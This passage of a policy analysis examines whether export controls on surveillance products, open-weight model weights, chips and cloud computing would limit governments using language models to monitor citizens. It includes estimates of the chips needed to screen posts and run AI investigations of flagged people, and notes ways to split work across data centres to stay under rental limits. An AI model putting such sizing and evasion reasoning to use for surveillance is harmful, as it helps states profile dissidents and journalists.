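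The US had tried the same measure on much larger companies. In October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlytek, which builds software for Chinese courts and police.

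The listings restricted what these companies could buy from the US, but not what they could sell. According to the Associated Press, Nvidia and Intel had helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their camera systems, but ended partnerships with the top two in 2019. IBM suspended business with Huadi the same year, although Huadi was not one of the eight.

Hikvision's annual revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 81 billion in 2021. iFlytek kept selling to Chinese courts and prosecutors, who use its Spark model and the 206 System.

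The companies might have grown faster without the listings, so these figures don't rule out an effect. Losing American chips could have raised their costs or made their products worse, and neither would be visible in total revenue, which also combines police work with ordinary business such as cameras for shops. The trade data of Beraja and colleagues extend two years past the listings, but the study was not designed to test their effect. A useful study would compare the listed companies' prices, performance and foreign orders over time with those of similar unlisted companies.

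The different results for Sandvine and iFlytek probably have a lot to do with their customers. Sandvine could stop selling to autocracies and keep selling to democracies. iFlytek's main market is China, whose government wanted it to continue and could support it. A threat to cut off American supplies works best on a company that can survive without the customers it is being pressed to drop. Few Chinese companies that sell public-opinion monitoring could do that.

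### What the EU's 2021 rules changed

The European Union controls surveillance exports by type of product, regardless of who makes it. Its revised export regulation, which took effect in September 2021, covers "cyber-surveillance items", which are specially designed to monitor people covertly through information and telecommunication systems. Some are listed and always need an export licence. The rest need one if the authorities tell the exporter that the items may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If an exporter's own checks find such a risk, it has to tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

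Pakistan offers a partial test, because two European companies appear among its suppliers. The Thales software seems to fall clearly outside the definition. Global Voices identifies it in the leak as Sentinel HASP, which stops customers from running software without a valid licence. Geedge used it to protect its own products. Any software company might buy such a program, and it was not designed for covert surveillance. A general-purpose language model from a European developer such as Mistral would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason.

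Utimaco's interception system is much closer to what the regulation describes. Pakistani officers use it through Datafusion's monitoring centre, so a European licensing office would have to consider the Pakistani agencies as well as the Emirati company. Germany's export control office acknowledged a letter from Amnesty International but did not answer its questions. Amnesty's summary doesn't date each shipment, so the system may have left Germany before the 2021 rules applied. The case is therefore good evidence that European technology supports surveillance in Pakistan, but not that those rules failed to stop it.

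To judge the rules, researchers would need to know which sales European governments refused, which ones companies abandoned before applying, and where those buyers went. The regulation requires annual figures on licence applications and decisions for cyber-surveillance items, which help researchers track refusals. The figures leave out sales that companies dropped after consulting their lawyers, before applying, and sales that companies never thought needed a licence.

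## What would restricting the export of models change?

Export restrictions would do little to stop governments from sorting posts with language models, because capable open-weight models are already free to download. They would do more to limit uses that need better models than today's, such as long investigations by AI agents. The United States has tried to control only the weights of closed models. China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models, proposed export controls in October 2026 that would let open releases continue.

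### How American law treats weights

Export law requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information to a foreigner. Weights fit this scheme fairly well because one party can hand them to another as a file. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreigner access to a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology under American rules. Answering a foreigner's prompts probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights. The rules also exempt software already in wide circulation, partly to protect free access to information.

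The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the rule revised the limits on chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning the calculations a computer performs during training. A common estimate is

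operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model named in the Qianyue code, on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations. The threshold was almost 140 times higher, so the rule would not have covered a model like this even if Meta had kept the weights secret.

Published weights were exempt regardless of size because, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, nobody can contain a file's distribution once it is public.

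In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The control on weights has no practical effect, though legal sources differ on the rule's status. Harvard Law Review treats it as gone, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it.

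The Commerce Department went further in June 2026, but only against one company. It had learned of a possible way to get around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, which might help hackers. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented. BIS had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

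As of early December 2026, American export law leaves developers free to publish weights. The newest BIS rule, in force since 19 November, covers chips and remote access to them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The department could try sending developers a letter like Anthropic's before they publish a model, but the courts might not uphold it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, which the US Constitution protects.

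American officials have even less power over Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A listing might not stop a developer from publishing its models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons and still publishes the weights of its GLM models.

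### What China has proposed

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Models that companies have already published would be exempt, and future open releases would get an automatic licence.

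Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), so the next model of that size would need such a licence. Llama 3.1 8B is 250 times smaller than the threshold, and most models a censor would use to sort posts are also far below it.

The draft is stricter about specialised systems. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. A model that Chinese police had trained on their own files might fall under that ban, even if the general model it was built on stayed free to download.

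Companies also have to register to release models openly and license them abroad. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so. It also said the controls would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or paid interfaces, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration presumably gives officials advance notice of a release and a chance to object.

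Releases have continued so far. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3's weights were public within a week of the draft. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

In July, Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). CNAS (2026) notes that the options went as far as barring public release.

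Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) argued that Beijing had not decided whether to restrict them. Xi Jinping had just called for open source and "controllability" in the same speech. Because the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, Webster infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Open release helps Chinese companies attract investment and staff. It also reduces the computing they need to serve users, which matters when chips are scarce, and undercuts expensive American models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open release builds a market for Chinese AI chips.

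Webster thinks officials are unlikely to change their minds because dissidents might use open models to organise against the Communist Party, a possibility people often raise. Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor their posts, the models have some political discipline built in, and the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware. The hardware argument is weak for small models, which run on a laptop. The platform argument is stronger, because a dissident who writes a leaflet with a private model still has to distribute it where the state can trace it.

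Webster considers the risk of hacking against Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. The draft released two months later supports this view. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict tools that find software flaws. If Beijing limits open release, it will probably start with very large models or models capable of hacking, neither of which is needed to read people's posts.

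### Why nobody can recall a published model

The June order was able to cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the weights were on machines that Anthropic controlled. A similar order could not disable a downloaded model, which runs without contacting its developer and is easy to copy. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Even Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, would fit on a 3-terabyte hard drive.

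Downloaded models go out of date, but a censor can add new topics to the policy, and old models are evidently good enough to interest the police. The versions named in the Chinese cases, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were all public by January 2025.

### What a government could still run

If American developers stopped publishing weights in December 2026, a government that wanted the best open-weight model would lose nothing, because that model is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users who distrust Chinese models would lose more. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development "risks getting the answer backward", since it probably wouldn't slow China. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned the US against broad restrictions, though many have a commercial interest in open models.

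If only Chinese developers stopped, agencies elsewhere would keep their copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro and wait for an American model to overtake it. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 84 days behind Kimi on 3 December. If American open-weight developers kept pace with the leading closed models, they would match Kimi about 12 weeks after that, and each further advance would also reach the public about 12 weeks later than it otherwise would.

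Chinese agencies would lose almost nothing, because companies could still sell or give them models inside China. Foreign agencies could use a Chinese model online if they were willing to let the company read their requests. Beijing could also license the weights to governments it likes. A Chinese company might then install and update the model, as Geedge does with its filter, and the government using it would depend on that company far more than if it had downloaded the weights for free. Such a deal is *possible*, but none has been documented.

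If developers in both countries had stopped publishing model weights on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained the best open-weight model until a developer in another country published a better one. If none did, the lag behind closed models would grow from about three months to about 15 within a year. This would matter little for sorting posts, such as finding complaints about a mayor, because the task will be no harder in 2027. It might also matter little for matching pseudonymous accounts, since the experiments on that task used older closed models with lower general scores than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Agencies would fall behind mainly in programming and long investigations.

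| Who stops publishing | Best open-weight model left | Chinese agencies | Agencies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developers | Kimi K3.1 Pro, then its Chinese successors | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Chinese developers | Kimi K3.1 Pro, until an American model overtakes it | Almost no effect, since they can get models at home | Better models arrive about 12 weeks later |
| Both | Kimi K3.1 Pro, until another country's model overtakes it | Almost no effect, since they can get models at home | Little effect on sorting; growing disadvantage in harder work |

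The table assumes that everyone obeys. Leaks, theft and distillation would all make the restrictions weaker.

### Do weaker measures work?

A developer could publish its weights under a licence that forbids surveillance. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 already prohibits espionage, but whoever wrote the Qianyue code chose the model anyway. No study seems to have measured how many others such terms have deterred. The terms might influence a company that has assets in a country where the developer can sue and wants to keep its Western customers. They matter much less to a Chinese police bureau, which Meta would probably have to sue in a Chinese court.

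Delaying a model's release protects against hacking better than it protects against surveillance. If a developer holds back a model that finds software flaws, other companies can use the time to fix them, but exiles can't do much during a three-month delay to make their old posts harder to analyse. A delay also has no effect on tasks that existing models do well. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a tiered approach, in which the decision to release a model depends on its abilities and current conditions. For surveillance, that would help only with abilities that no public model yet has.

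Developers can't leave ordinary reading comprehension out of a model, but they could leave out a language. Something like this has already happened by accident with Uyghur and Tibetan, and the Chinese state responded by paying for its own models. The gap has probably delayed the state and added to its spending. It has also left Uyghurs and Tibetans without good tools in their own languages, so leaving out a language on purpose would harm the people the restriction is supposed to protect.

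Limits on services are more promising because they apply to companies with staff and contracts. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the help an agency buys to fine-tune, install or repair a model. Even a large state company may need such help. China Mobile's Tibet branch, for example, advertised for a contractor to move its Tibetan model onto new servers. In Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*, three researchers from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute call for limits on exports of surveillance and opinion-shaping technology, and for human-rights checks on AI supply chains, especially on vendors of public-opinion tools.

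The best evidence for this approach comes from older technology. The American listing of Sandvine changed which countries the company sold to, but nobody has shown that it reduced censorship in those countries. A limit on AI services would probably work best against a state with few engineers and no friendly supplier. It would not have stopped Mali's consultant, who apparently lived and worked in Bamako. An agency with its own engineers needs little help, since Meta fine-tuned the first Llama Guard on a single machine.

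### What open weights offer dissidents and small states

The Human Rights Foundation supports open weights, although it was a partner in the Australian study of Chinese AI repression. It argues that individuals under any government can download a model, change it and run it privately. A journalist could translate a leaked document on a laptop without sending it to OpenAI or a Chinese company. No company could then refuse the request, ban the journalist's account or share logs of the work with the police.

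The tools for this exist. LM Studio runs models on an ordinary computer, and SayIt reads documents aloud on a Mac without sending them anywhere. A company called Tinfoil runs Kimi K3, which is too large for a personal computer, on its own hardware and says encryption keeps it from reading users' prompts. HRF warns that this is the company's own claim and that the service offers less protection than a local model. HRF also funds Maple, another company whose products it recommends, so it is not a neutral reviewer.

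Using a model privately doesn't make its answers reliable, and HRF concedes that Kimi K3 can repeat Chinese propaganda. CEPA describes a test by Estonia's foreign intelligence service in which DeepSeek hid important information about Estonian security. In another audit, DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's position. A Russian exile who used DeepSeek privately in Russian could still get the Kremlin's version of the war.

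HRF's newsletter does not name a dissident or journalist who has used an open-weight model in this way, so the use HRF cares most about counts as *possible*. The lack of named examples may reflect success, because someone who works privately and safely leaves no record.

Other benefits of open weights have better support. Waight and colleagues could retrain Llama 2 to measure the effect of Chinese state media because they had its weights. CEPA also cites a Swedish-funded study that found that a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages were built on Qwen models. These are civilian projects, but they suggest that developers in countries without a leading AI company can adapt a model to local needs.

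The June order gave small states another reason to want their own copies of models. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks because of a decision in Washington, while one that ran Kimi or Llama could have kept using it. There is no documented case of a government switching to an open-weight model during the cutoff.

| Use of open-weight models | Evidence |
|---|---|
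| Researchers retrain models to study state influence | Confirmed |
| Developers adapt Qwen for Ugandan languages and Brazilian law | Reported |
| Dissidents and journalists work without exposing their files | Tools available; use possible |
| Small states keep working when a closed model is cut off | Possible |
| Chinese police and prisons use DeepSeek | Use confirmed; abilities reported |
| Teams targeting Chinese dissidents try DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | Reported |
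| Iranian and Chinese operators run fake accounts | Reported |
| Qianyue finds calls to protest abroad | In development; deliveries to officials reported |

The evidence in the table is stronger for police use than for use by dissidents. But all the confirmed cases of police use are in China, where export limits would have almost no effect. Police elsewhere might still get newer models from a vendor or an allied government. A journalist in exile would usually have to use an older model or send sensitive questions to a company that can read them.

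## What would restricting chips and cloud computing change?

Limits on chips can slow the training of leading models, but they hardly affect a government that only wants to run an existing model on its citizens' posts. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while reading every post on a large platform takes roughly 15 to 150. Limits would have more effect on a government that wanted to use AI agents to investigate everyone its software flags, because that could take thousands of chips.

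### How many chips each job takes

This formula gives the number of chips for training:

chips needed = training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds available)

Suppose a leading model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the developer has 90 days. If an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, which might be realistic at about 40 percent of its top speed, the developer would need about 32,000 of them. Some recent models have probably taken several times as much computing, and developers also need chips for experiments before the main training run.

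Fine-tuning is far cheaper because someone else has already paid for the original training. Eight H100s could fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens of police files, or about 750 million words, in roughly four hours. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on the 100 billion words of Arabic that Israel's Unit 8200 collected would take 64 H100s about 25 days, assuming that Arabic needs no more tokens per word than English.

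| Job | Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | About 32,000 |
| Teaching a 70-billion-parameter model a dialect | 100 billion words in 25 days | 64 |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on an agency's files | 750 million words in four hours | 8 |
| Reading 100 million posts a day | Small model, short answers | 15 at best; 150 if ten times less efficient |

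The chip time for that one training run would be enough to read the platform's posts for more than 500 years.

Training a model and screening posts with it also differ in how closely the chips have to work together. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over fast connections, so they have to be in one cluster or a few closely linked ones. Each post can be screened separately, so a censor can spread the work over old or mismatched chips in several buildings, and if one server fails, the others can keep working.

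### What the American rules cover

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It still considers licences for Nvidia's H200, a generation older than the Blackwell chips, but Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under them, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, sets the conditions for these licences. A company may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must check who its own customers are to "screen and prevent unauthorized remote access to unauthorized parties". The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the exporter to list any remote users from eight places, including China, Iran and Russia.

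Chinese companies could get around the limits on chip exports by renting chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside export law, so data centres abroad could legally rent Chinese customers chips that those customers could not import. A Chinese company could not freely buy the chips for a foreign branch, because exports to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the branch is. BIS repeated the licence requirement in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese company could still use chips that another company owned. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company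 called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

The rule of 19 November 2026 limits such rentals. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of closed models, so American export law now has no general control on any model weights.

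"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone from exploiting technology "in ways that threaten U.S. national security". The statement does not mention human rights or surveillance. The licence conditions for China concern American chip supplies and unauthorised users, not what a buyer does to its own citizens. American export law deals with repression mainly by listing particular buyers, as it did with police bodies in Xinjiang in 2019. In 2020 BIS also adopted a policy of considering human rights when it reviews most licence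 applications, but officials weigh them against other concerns, and the policy does not affect sales that need no licence.

Congress may tighten the chip controls through its annual defence bill. Lawmakers moved to add three measures aimed at China in July, and Beijing objected, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes what each would do:

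- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and would give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

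None of the three proposals was law on 4 December. As Faisal describes them, they also deal with where chips go and who uses them. Location tracking could show that a server sold to Malaysia is in Shanghai, but not whether it is being used to train a model or to read posts.

Small quantities of chips are the hardest to control. Fifteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

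### A job the limit would stop, and one it would not

A Chinese company that monitors public opinion could rent 15 H100s in Malaysia to read 100 million posts a day. That would use 2 percent of the limit in the November rule, and a system ten times less efficient would use 20 percent. The data centre might still need a licence if it also had larger Chinese customers, but the monitoring company could then rent from another data centre.

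Investigating people takes far more computing. On the imaginary platform, the first model flags 2,088,000 posts a day, and 185,400 remain after an independent check. Suppose each post has a different author, and an AI agent has to process a million tokens of posts, search results and its own notes to investigate one of them. Suppose also that a large model handles 1,000 tokens a second per H100. The number of chips is then

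chips needed = (people per day × tokens per person) ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 86,400)

| Who the agents investigate | People per day | H100s needed | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortlist | 1,000 | 12 | 2% |
| Authors still flagged after the check | 185,400 | 2,146 | Nearly 3 times |
| Everyone the first model flags | 2,088,000 | 24,167 | 32 times |

A company could not investigate everyone the first model flags from one unlicensed data centre abroad. It might escape the rule by splitting the list among unconnected centres, since each investigation is independent of the others. Three centres would be enough for the 185,400 people who remain after the check. Investigating all 2,088,000 would take 32 centres, each close to the limit, and it would be hard to arrange that many without anyone noticing.

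The limit therefore does the least for people already on a watchlist. Agents could investigate 1,000 of them a day with the computing power of 12 H100s, fewer than the 14 chips needed just to hold a model as large as Amazon's Ergo in memory. The limit would mostly protect people nobody has singled out yet, by forcing an agency to choose whom to investigate.

The figures for tokens and speed are assumptions, and better chips and software will reduce the chip time each investigation needs. If an agency could do twice as much work within the limit each year, a single data centre could handle the 185,400 investigations after about a year and a half. Money would also constrain a poorer state, with or without export controls. At $25,000 each, 2,146 H100s would cost about $54 million, nearly twice what Russia's regulator has spent on its traffic filter.

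### Slower Chinese models

Chip controls could also affect a censor indirectly, by delaying or weakening the next open-weight models. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters (carried by The Business Times) that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Faisal explains in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026) that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027.

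Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed models when Moonshot published it. If each successor also started two months behind, and no other developer released a better open-weight model in between, a release every six months would let the lag grow to eight months before each new model, with an average of five. With one release a year, the lag would reach 14 months and average eight.

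Other developers would fill some of that gap, because Ergo was only 84 days behind Kimi in early December. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

The evidence for the slowdown is still thin. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access, which had not happened by late November. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, but one source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. The November rule had been in force for only a week, and the same source said it could delay the release from the end of the year to early 2027 or later.

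Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, compared with about 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Z.ai has published the weights of earlier GLM models. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.4's weights would fit on ten H100s, while GLM-5.5's would need at least 38. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to make models that need fewer chips, which are also easier for police forces to run.

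Delaying Kimi K4 would not affect a censor who sorts posts with Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, which date from 2024. The delay would matter more to an agency that wants AI agents to work for hours without supervision, since that work gains most from a more reliable model. If such a model were delayed by six months, people would benefit because officers would still have to supervise long investigations closely during that time. The benefit would be real but temporary, and it would depend on no other open-weight model reaching the same level first.

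### Chinese-made chips

A Chinese agency that could not get Nvidia chips could use Huawei's, as China Mobile's Tibet branch planned to do for its Tibetan model. iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, says it used Huawei hardware to train Spark, the model it sells to Chinese courts and prosecutors.

Chinese chips are a better substitute for running models than for training the best ones. Ahmed lists China's still-maturing chip technology among the pressures on the country's AI developers. Slow chips and unreliable software cause the most trouble in large training clusters, where thousands of chips have to keep pace with one another. A censor using a model to read posts can make up for slow chips by using more of them. If a Chinese chip ran a small model at a fifth of an H100's speed, the platform would need about 73 Chinese chips instead of 15 H100s.

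The agency would probably pay more for electricity and spend longer getting the software to work, but 73 chips are few enough that it would hardly have to compete with Chinese AI developers for them. Running agents on every flagged author would take 10,730 Chinese chips in place of the 2,146 H100s, if each ran at a fifth of the speed, and a developer such as Z.ai might badly want those chips for training.

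The MATCH Act could eventually reduce the number of advanced chips China makes by restricting the machines and repairs its factories rely on. A shortage would constrain developers long before it affected a police force that needs fewer than a hundred chips. Nvidia also still made $2.4 billion in a single quarter from selling less advanced chips in China.

Chinese companies could also offer such chips to foreign governments, perhaps along with a model and engineers. No such sale for monitoring text is documented, so this is only *possible*.

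### Data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere

While it restricts China's access to computing, the US government is encouraging other countries to buy American AI. It is setting up an office as the main national gateway for these exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 export packages put together by groups of companies, and said it would take applications for particular deals from 30 November. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use the export programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway.

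The largest recent deal is with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can receive up to 100,000 of them. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

The deal adds little to Qatar's ability to sort text. The country has about three million residents, and if each wrote ten posts or messages a day, five H100s would be enough to process them all. Qatar could already rent that many. The deal would matter more for work that needs more computing, such as transcribing phone calls, training models on Gulf dialects or running agents. Based on the earlier example, one percent of the 300,000 chips would be enough to investigate 185,400 people a day. There is no documented case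 of Qatar doing any of this to its residents with a language model, so it is only *possible*. A government with more chips must still intercept private messages or obtain them from a company.

Who runs the data centre matters even if the model is open-weight. A cloud company knows who its customers are and can close their accounts, so it has some of the power that a developer gives up by publishing weights. Microsoft used that power against Unit 8200, but only after press reports. Encryption can also keep a cloud company from seeing what text a customer's model processes. American operators in Qatar could refuse a security agency as Microsoft did, at some risk to their business there. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, would find it harder to refuse because it would have to police agencies of its own state.

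According to the department's announcement, there are "rigorous" conditions on physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement does not mention human rights, surveillance or outside auditors, though the full agreement may contain more. The conditions it describes help keep out banned Chinese companies, but an identity check on Qatar's interior ministry would not show whether the ministry was using the computing for surveillance.

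Nvidia may soon be able to check some exported chips itself. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) covers measures the company announced on 30 November. According to Faisal, Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the processors for American government audits. An auditor could use this software to find missing chips, but would need access to a ministry's requests, or a witness, to find out whether the ministry is using the chips to profile its critics.

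The US could attach more conditions to chip sales, because many buyers need its permission. The November rule restored licence requirements for chips going to three groups of countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and Belarus, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. A licence could forbid the buyer from using the chips to track dissidents or journalists, and require it to report which government agencies rent them and to admit independent auditors.

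Such terms would be most useful against large projects that need a big data centre. Small projects are easy to move elsewhere, and rental prices are falling for now. The Business Times reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Even if a B300 were no faster than the older B200, a government could rent enough of them to read the imaginary platform's 100 million daily posts for about $860 a day.
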